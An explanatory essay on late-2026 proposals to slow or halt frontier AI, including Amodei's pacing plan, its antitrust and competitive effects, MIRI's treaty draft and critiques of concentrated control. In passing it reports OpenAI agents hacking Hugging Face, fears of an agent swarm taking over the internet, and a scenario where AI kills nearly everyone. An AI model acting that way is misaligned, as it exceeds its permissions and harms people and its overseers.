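On September 12, 2026, three months after the withdrawal order, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed that his company and its closest rivals at the frontier slow the rate at which they improve their models. Earlier accusations had mostly concerned rules that companies wanted governments to impose. This plan also called for competitors to agree among themselves to slow down, which competition law usually treats as a conspiracy against customers.

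On September 8, a few days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his complaint that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon thought their safety work was too weak to withstand the pressure of competition, but he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

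Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A company that exaggerates danger to impress customers might welcome that estimate, but it would hardly want an employee to say it lacked a plan.

The idea of a slowdown predated that week. In June, Anthropic had said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, according to a report by the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Amodei had changed his mind more recently. In January he had thought a slowdown was basically impossible because autocracies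 would keep going, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026).

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown would have done little good in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

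By "pacing" he means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The first essay sets out three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, gives an outline for American legislation.

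| | First essay, September 12 | Second essay, November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic admits a team with employee-like access and asks governments to make other frontier companies do so | A law requires this of every frontier company |
| Common standards | Companies in democratic countries agree on them | Mandatory risk assessments, and testing by agencies or by organizations they license |
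| Speed | Limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with no figure | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve future ones |
| Government | Helps companies coordinate and negotiates abroad | Can block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk |

The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. Amodei gives METR as an example of a suitable organization.

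Two provisions of the second essay count against the view that Anthropic wants a single friendly regulator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law to mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. A company trying to shield itself would more likely have asked for federal law to override stricter state laws and for compliance to protect it from liability.

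*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly supported Amodei by the night of September 12. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman matched the commitment to evaluators. He also said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", which allows for a slowdown of almost any size. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Nvidia's Huang had spoken against the idea two days before Amodei's essay appeared. Trump called the fear behind the proposal a hoax.

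Two months later, Leicht (2026) observed in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would involve. As a result, he wrote, opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters promise benefits it wouldn't bring. Several of the objections below are fair to one version of the plan but not another.

### A cartel proposed in public

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts accept no justification for them. Standard examples are price-fixing and agreements to limit output, such as three steelmakers agreeing to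 close a furnace each.

A joint slowdown looks much like that, because competitors would agree not to develop or release products for a time. Safety may not be an accepted defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the Sherman Act's basic premise that competition is good for people. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But for a company to join a slowdown, its lawyers would have to advise it to risk years of litigation and triple damages on that possibility.

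How much risk a company takes depends on how it arranges the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four versions of a scheme in which developers test models for dangerous abilities and stop work on those that fail. Felstead's analysis gives them very different legal prospects:

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
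| Companies agree to pause together | High, because a court may see a plain limit on output |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Lower, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product |
| A law requires the pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a voluntary agreement work would also prove in court that it existed. Like members of a cartel, companies won't hold back unless each can verify that the others are doing so and punish any that cheat.

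Amodei knew about the antitrust problem. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), his first essay called for the government to mediate and to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

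On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers, who would wait longer for better models. The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance, and it cites the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. It relies on no leaked documents or confidential witnesses.

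The plaintiffs' case is about what the agreement would do. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they could win even if every executive involved sincerely held those concerns. They also have to show that an agreement exists. Several executives praising the same essay is weaker evidence of an agreement than a timetable with penalties would be, though a judge may find the weeks of private work among three of the companies relevant.

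Others attacked the motive. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse", although they want safety talks to go ahead under a different structure. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration rejected the idea in similar terms. It also describes the exemption that AI companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow one. If that description is accurate, the difference is better evidence for the accusers than the essay is, because a company that only needs to compare test results doesn't need permission to discuss how fast everyone will release products.

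The fact that the request was public counts against ordinary collusion, which is secret. It doesn't show whether the aim is to prevent a disaster or to protect profits, because anyone who wants Congress to change the law has to ask in public. Anthropic had also raised the legal problem before its stock listing was close. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites an earlier request by the company for regulators to issue guidance on what safety coordination the law permits.

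Many specialists also prefer guidance. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI should get special protection, and almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common answer was that existing law was adequate, with help from the agencies. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter telling companies beforehand whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

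Industries have also agreed to hold back safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay air-pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. An agreement to slow innovation can therefore be worse for the public than ordinary price-fixing if nobody outside the industry decides what gets slowed.

Felstead wants any protection for AI companies to be narrow, with conditions that stop it from becoming cover for collusion. Some conditions would make an agreement much less useful to a cartel without making it less safe:

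- An outside evaluator decides when a model must wait. Companies give their plans to the evaluator and not to one another.
- The agreement covers named dangers, such as AI systems that improve themselves without supervision. It does not cover prices, customers, wages or models already on sale.
- Developers that are still behind the frontier are free to catch up.
- The terms are public, and they expire unless a government agency renews them.

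The condition about prices matters because a cartel profits by selling less at a higher price. Under a well-designed slowdown, Anthropic and OpenAI could still cut prices and sell as much access to their existing models as their computers could supply. Customers would lose the improvements to the models but would still benefit from competition over everything else.

By November, Amodei's main proposal was legislation, the version of the slowdown with the least antitrust risk. Legislation answers the plaintiffs' complaint better than it answers Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation for their own benefit, because a law can legally keep new competitors out.

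### Which limits keep a follower behind

Whether Amodei's plan would be such a barrier depends on its details. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) says that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". In August, Amodei answered an earlier accusation by saying that whether regulation favors big companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", as Fortune reported.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower, with capability measured in months of progress at today's speed. Without a limit, both advance by one month every month. A speed limit cuts this to half a month. The table shows the leader's lead under different rules.

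| Rule | Now | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Half speed for everyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fixed ceiling, six months above the leader's present level | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Half speed for any company that has reached the leader's present level | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Half speed only for companies above a revenue threshold that the follower never reaches | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

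Limiting everyone to half speed favors the leader, even though its lead still equals six months of progress at the original pace. The follower now needs twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's current level, so the leader has twice as long to sell something nobody else can match. A more talented follower that could improve 20% faster than the leader would catch up in 30 months without the limit, but would never catch up under it.

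But without limits, the lead might not stay at six months. Suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough at research to double the leader's speed, while the follower's does not. After a year, the leader would be 18 months ahead. If both were held to half the original speed, the lead would still be six months. Amodei says he fears this kind of acceleration. In that case the limit would keep the follower from falling further behind, even though the same rule entrenches the leader under ordinary competition.

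A fixed ceiling closes the gap because the leader has to wait there while the follower catches up. The leader would keep its customers and reputation, but the two companies would start level when officials raised the ceiling. Amodei rejects a pause, which is a ceiling at the present level, as infeasible and undesirable. He has reasons unrelated to profit, including the lost benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would get ahead. But a suspicious observer can fairly point out that a pause is also the kind of limit that would hurt a leading company most.

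The rules in the last two rows both exempt the follower at first. When the exemption depends on revenue, the follower eventually passes the leader and becomes the most advanced developer with no speed limit, which defeats the purpose of the rule. When it depends on capability, the follower must also slow down once it gets halfway to the leader. This second rule gives nearly all the safety of a general speed limit while protecting the leader less, so by Yandle's test, only a company that wants protection from competitors should resist it.

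Amodei's waiting period could either narrow the leader's advantage or preserve it. It would apply to a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", and its effect depends largely on which model is used for comparison. If the comparison is with the best model anyone has, the leader would have to wait and followers could close part of the gap. If the comparison is with the company's own previous model, followers would also have to wait, even to reach a level the leader passed months before. In his first essay, Amodei promised time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which sounds more like the second rule.

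In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) complains more broadly that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way. Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already follows, which in Karpf's view gives it an advantage over its competitors. Karpf also doubts the evaluators would be independent. The law places government supervisors at desks among bank staff, but he argues that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's office for a fifth of an Anthropic salary will sooner or later apply for a job there, and that one who earns a full Anthropic salary from the company's investors wouldn't be independent either.

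The November essay's proposal would address part of this by making evaluators compulsory and having governments license the organizations that test models. It leaves open how evaluators would be paid, but a fee on every large developer could again fund them. Congress could also bar evaluators from joining a company for some years after they inspect it. Karpf would rather have the Federal Trade Commission enforce existing law aggressively than let the industry shape new rules.

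### Anthropic's stock listing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his first essay. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincerely worried, but points out that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Trent is less generous. He describes existential risk as the company's marketing department and says that Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and the essay all advertised the same product.

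On October 26, six weeks after the essay, Anthropic filed its plan to go public. Fortune reported that the structure gives ordinary shareholders almost no control. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board, and one special share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Impatient shareholders would therefore find it hard to make Anthropic abandon a slowdown. But the structure also leaves many decisions about AI to seven people and a small board of trustees, even though Anthropic says AI is too dangerous for unchecked private decisions.

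A further filing on November 2 gave results for the third quarter, which Fortune also reported:

| Third quarter of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion, against $1.4 billion a year earlier |
| Growth over the previous quarter | About 47%, down from about 144% |
| Operating result | Loss of $567 million, after a profit in the second quarter |
| Net loss | $23.3 billion, mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes |
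| Future spending commitments | About $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure |

These figures give Anthropic a reason to fear a slowdown. At its third-quarter rate, the company takes in $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. It has to keep growing quickly to pay for them. According to Karpf, Anthropic was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion, and much of that presumably depends on models it hasn't built yet. If those models arrive a year late, the revenue from them will also be late, but the data center payments may still be due on schedule.

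They also show how a slowdown could help Anthropic. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. The loss was about 3% of revenue, so a modest saving on computing would have turned it into a profit. If all the frontier companies trained new models less often, each model would stay on sale longer and earn back more of its cost. That could suit a company that is ahead, as Karpf thinks Anthropic is.

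So the effect on Anthropic's profits probably depends on who else slows down. A slowdown that included every serious competitor might raise them. A slowdown by Anthropic alone would almost certainly lower them, because customers would move to OpenAI or Google. A slowdown that covered the American leaders but not Meta or the Chinese developers would be somewhere in between, and might get worse for Anthropic each month. The steps Anthropic takes alone are therefore much better evidence of its motive than the ones it will take only if others do.

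The essay was in some ways an odd advertisement for a share sale, since it warned investors that the product might soon be able to wreck the internet, called for a government power to restrict it, and led to an antitrust suit within a week. The timing still fits the hype hypothesis reasonably well, but it also fits a response to the July hack and to the resignation four days earlier.

### The American lead

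Chinese commentators have called the proposal a Cold War tactic, meant to preserve America's advantage in the name of safety. They can point to Amodei's own positions. He promises that pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", wants to keep export controls on chips, and, according to Mowshowitz, supports three bills in Congress as ways of restraining China. A Chinese developer could read the whole plan as a request to stay behind the United States.

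The slowdown itself, however, is a poor tactic for that purpose. If American companies go at half speed and a Chinese company six months behind does not, the Chinese company catches up in a year and then pulls ahead (last row of the table). A government that cared only about winning would skip the slowdown and keep the chip controls. Amodei's combination makes more sense as an attempt to slow down without losing, with the controls holding China back enough to allow the delay. He also wants Washington to seek cooperation with Beijing on safety, and he praised the two governments' new hotline for reporting AI incidents.

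The commentators are therefore right that the plan is not neutral between the two countries. They would need other evidence to show that the danger is an excuse, since many people fear both losing control of AI and Chinese power. But even if the objection is unfair, it matters in practice, because China is unlikely to accept limits that it believes an American company designed to keep it behind. Without China, the American companies could slow down only briefly.

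### Too mild to be sincere

The journalist Judd Legum, by contrast, criticized the plan as too weak to be sincere. In his view, someone who really expected a swarm of agents to seize the internet within a year would do more than invite some evaluators into the office. Puel, who translated and introduced the first essay for French readers, also called Anthropic's unilateral steps modest, but noted that no AI company had made such commitments alone before.

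The second essay added two voluntary steps whose size it is possible to estimate. Anthropic would try out a waiting period of 14 days before using a new model for AI research, and would delay one pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and wants a much larger slowdown, put the essay's measures through its own model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the median results:

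| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, since the rest of Anthropic's research would continue, though Lifland suspects the model slightly understates the effect. The figures for the longer waiting period are based on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. All these estimates are very uncertain, but they are far below the extra year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

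The weakness of these measures is hard to reconcile with the cartel objection. Conspiring companies would gain too little from delaying their products by two or three days to justify risking a lawsuit with triple damages. If Anthropic wanted to protect its lead, it should have pressed for long delays that bound the companies behind it. The mild measures fit the hype hypothesis better, because a company that wanted credit for caution without sacrificing much would choose small steps with good publicity.

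A sincere company might choose small steps too. If Amodei believes that Anthropic does more good at the front than behind, he'll give up only as much speed as it can lose while staying there. He says openly that leading makes the company's example more powerful. Coxon had rejected this reasoning when he resigned. Someone can hold it honestly and still use it to excuse almost anything, since there is always a less careful competitor. Mowshowitz, who finds Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

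Lifland's group calls the second essay a step in the right direction and doesn't treat its mildness as a sign of bad faith. It supports the risk assessments, testing and evaluators, and considers the 14-day wait useful practice. It disagrees with Amodei about the size of the problem. He thinks good choices can make the risk very small, apparently without much help from abroad. Lifland expects reducing the risk that far to take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal.

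They also disagree about the method. Amodei would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match. Lifland would put more trust in caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. When officials have to judge whether a model is safe enough, he expects disputes that current science can't settle. He still agrees that the government should be able to block a model, because he trusts companies even less than officials to weigh the risks of the companies' own work. Someone trying to help Anthropic gain a monopoly would be unlikely to hold this view, but it would give officials more power over AI than Amodei has asked for.

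## Proposals for an international halt, and the control they would require

Amodei would let AI companies continue at a controlled pace, but others who warn about AI want governments to stop the most advanced work altogether, perhaps for decades. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI sells no AI, and a halt would ruin the plans of the companies that do. Its staff could still gain influence, donations and book sales from the fear of AI, but those rewards are small compared with a monopoly. But the control Yudkowsky and Soares ask for goes far beyond California's laws and the proposals in Amodei's essays.

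In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's, so a ban in one country would not be enough. Since nobody knows how much computing power is too much, they would set the limit low, and suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 unless international inspectors monitor the chips. They would also ban publishing research that makes AI more powerful or efficient, and they accept that governments might have to destroy a data center that defied the ban.

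According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of Congress and others had asked what legislation would help. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out MIRI's answer in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a moratorium modeled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

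### What the agreement would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition and press every other country to join. The agreement's main rule would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

| Training run, in computing operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, after the developer hands over its code and data for review |
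| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would have covered it. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the ban's threshold.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and put it in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies could still own the chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs to check operators' reports, and they might be able to switch chips off remotely. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center.

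Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The owner of a small unregistered cluster could therefore train a modest model but would need years to break the ban.

The agreement would also restrict research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, on spreading the training over many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Member countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited category. Research on specialized AI, for instance in medicine, would stay unrestricted. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in organizations that used to develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. In a footnote, they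 suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage another country's computers, seize its chips or bomb a data center there, even if that country had never joined. The agreement would forbid using such an attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and the attacker would have to explain the attack publicly. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and it would remain a possible target.

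### Who would hold the power

The United States and China would run this system. They are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which appoints the head of the technical body, funds the system and can amend the agreement without the consent of other members. Every positive decision needs both governments' approval, so either can block it. This protects them from each other but gives much less protection to countries such as Brazil or Kenya. A surprise inspection of an American site would need American approval. If the United States bombed a data center in a third country, the council could apparently rule against the attack only if the United States agreed.

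Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who already holds power in AI. Two rival governments are also less likely to conspire against the rest of the world than one government is to abuse its power alone. But if the two agreed on something, no other member could stop them.

The companies with the best models might also keep an advantage. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with a hundred times more computation than the new limit allows, but no newcomer could legally train an equal. A limit set above the leading models would let competitors catch up. Still, it would be strange for a company like Anthropic to seek this advantage, since it has to keep growing quickly to meet its spending commitments.

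### Why the limit would have to shrink

The most serious argument that a halt would concentrate control does not assume that anyone is dishonest. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. If research went on at that rate, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters to give the same protection:

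largest safe unmonitored cluster after t years = 16 / 3ᵗ

| Years of unrestricted research | Limit, in H100 chips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2, roughly a high-end gaming card |

After four years the inspectors would be interested in teenagers' bedrooms.

Scher and colleagues use this trend to justify the research ban. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to do so, so they propose restricting researchers instead. That choice is reasonable, but both options are bad and the plan requires one of them. The ban would also have to work very well. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly two years of ordinary progress in one step. If somebody leaked a discovery like that during a halt, officials would have to either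 let the halt fail or extend the monitoring to many more people. Anyone who believed human extinction was at stake would be under great pressure to extend it.

The problem has also become harder since MIRI published the draft. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research by themselves, so inspectors needed only to check that nobody was training new ones. A year later AI was helping to build its own successors, which was one of Amodei's reasons for proposing a slowdown. A halt that began now would probably also have to include some monitoring of how people use existing models, which is much harder than checking for new training. Scher and colleagues had warned of this and gave it as a reason to act early.

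### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's article *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines this problem for technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (a mix of benefit and harm). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but we don't know whether the urn contains one, and an invention can't be undone.

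His main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium that is very hard to make. Suppose physicists had discovered instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would do it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

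- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
- People's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

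Bostrom thinks that if nuclear weapons were easy to make, only extremely effective policing that stopped crimes before they happened would help. He imagines everyone wearing a necklace of cameras and microphones, with software that alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. He gives the device a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag", to remind readers how rulers could use it. He thinks dangers that come from states would require effective global governance.

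Bostrom has large reservations about the necklace, which critics often cite as a proposal. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. Even if it were true, that would not settle whether to build such a system, because surveillance and world government could create other dangers, including lasting tyranny. He also warns that building the system is risky even if nobody intends to turn it on.

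That warning applies to a milder-sounding proposal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) recommends that countries first build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI, and use it for a halt when they agree they need one. Building it would make a later halt much easier, but it would also give the same tools to a government that wanted to restrict its opponents' computing for other reasons.

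Advanced AI is currently more like a real nuclear weapon than like the easily made bomb Bostrom imagines. Developing it takes thousands of specialized chips, which come from a few factories and use enough electricity to be noticeable. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center of around 10,000 H100s. They argue for halting now partly because inspections can still be limited to such places. If AI does become as easy to make as Bostrom's bomb, the choice will be between monitoring everyone with the surveillance necklace he describes and accepting the danger.

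### Petti and the favorable ending of *AI 2027*

Matthew Petti, a journalist at the libertarian magazine Reason, argued in September 2026 that the safety movement makes AI less safe. He says would-be regulators, including industry leaders, want to keep AI in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". He argues that a ban on uncontrolled research would need tyrannical enforcement and would prevent the public from understanding AI or using it for self-defense.

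Petti does not accuse these people of pretending. He thinks that AI companies and their fiercest opponents share an "almost religious belief" that superintelligence will soon supplant humanity. He doubts some of the assumptions behind it, such as the idea that greater intelligence would be enough to override human will. He therefore claims that the danger is exaggerated and that the remedies concentrate control. His complaint about enforcement and research applies well to MIRI's agreement, but his talk of a monopoly fits licensing better, because the agreement would allow no company to train a frontier model.

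Petti's best example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), which presents two fictional scenarios about a company called OpenBrain. In one ending, the companies race and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, a committee of company and government representatives votes to slow down, and humans stay in control. Petti finds the happy ending dystopian too. In it, the government forces the American companies to consolidate and pushes China into an agreement on advanced computers, and the scenario ends with a "highly-federalized world government" run, in his summary, by a benevolent AI.

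He describes the consolidation fairly. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's five main American rivals, and most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain. But the scenario includes a notice that the slowdown ending "is not a recommendation". Its writers say they described what seemed most likely to leave humans in control, but do not endorse many of the choices in it and would recommend something quite different.

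The notice is a good answer to anyone who treats the ending as a confession of intent, but it is less reassuring about the ending as a forecast. People who had thought about the subject for years tried to imagine humanity surviving from that starting point, and the most plausible route they found depended on a few officials and one company.

By the time Petti wrote, the same group had published its recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and reach superintelligence in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists concentrated power in countries and companies among the problems the slowdown is meant to reduce. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the group considered a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S, but preferred to keep working on how to align and control AI.

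Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centers that each side could audit. Companies would keep training models there, under a ceiling that both countries raised together, and people everywhere could use the results. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans while AI systems worked on alignment. One reason Alexander gives for not waiting much longer is that training a dangerous model will take less and less hardware. Once academic hardware is enough, he writes, a deal between governments that distrust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few machines. Completely stopping the chip and algorithm progress that leads to that point could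 take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown.

Petti could have made a stronger case from this plan, because its writers do endorse it. Countries other than the United States and China would get benefits but would be what Alexander jokingly calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Around 2040, humans would give trusted AI systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that nobody could use them in a coup. Human leaders, including China's, would keep control of ordinary policy. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the plan as spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible. That is a fair description of the plan's aims up to the handover, but it is hard to see how people would reverse the handover if they had misjudged the AI.

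*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a sympathetic critique, objects that Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor all computing but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. MIRI's draft does have one, which requires the joint consent of Washington and Beijing, so readers can at least see who would hold the power.

### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more systematic case against restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades, with people in control of it. They call policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI "nonproliferation", and their argument against these runs roughly as follows:

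1. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread, and the cost keeps falling.
2. So restrictions will leak, and governments will need harsher measures to keep them working.
3. The few organizations that still have access will gain power, and everyone else will depend on their models.
4. A flaw in one of those models, or a bad decision by its owner, will then affect a large part of society at once.
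5. Meanwhile the public and independent researchers will have less practice and weaker tools for defending themselves.

They would rather make society resilient, for instance by improving software security and disease surveillance, so that it can withstand attacks no matter who carries them out. Unlike a ban on training, such defenses help against people who ignore the rules. They are also useful even if the fear of superintelligence is mistaken.

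Resilience works by limiting damage and learning from it. A hospital system shut down by a hacker, for example, can recover and install better software. This approach assumes that no single failure is final, but advocates of a halt think superintelligence would be a final one. Scher and colleagues add that attackers may sometimes have a lasting advantage, as perhaps with biological weapons, and that even where defenders eventually win, there may be a dangerous period first. They agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI could cause a disaster from which nobody recovers.

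Restriction could also centralize power in a way its supporters do not intend. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* disputes that going slower would make anyone more careful. It also warns that if campaigners convince Washington that AI will decide humanity's future and is too dangerous for private companies, the government might take over the technology for military use instead of stopping it. MIRI's agreement is meant to remove the incentive to do so by binding China too, but campaigners have to persuade governments first, and governments can accept the premise and reject the treaty. The withdrawal order of June 2026, which took two models off the market without stopping any training, was a small example of a government accepting only part of what safety advocates say.

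### Whether a race would concentrate power more

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". They point to centralized chips, monitored training and tracked researchers, and suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from keeping that power forever.

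A ban and a license also distribute power differently. Someone with the only license to build superintelligence would have a system that could do the work of many experts without tiring. An official who enforces a ban would have considerable power to inspect and punish, but no such system. This argument holds only if the ban also applies to governments. The agreement would apply to them, but inspectors might have less physical access to sensitive military and intelligence sites, where a secret project would be most dangerous.

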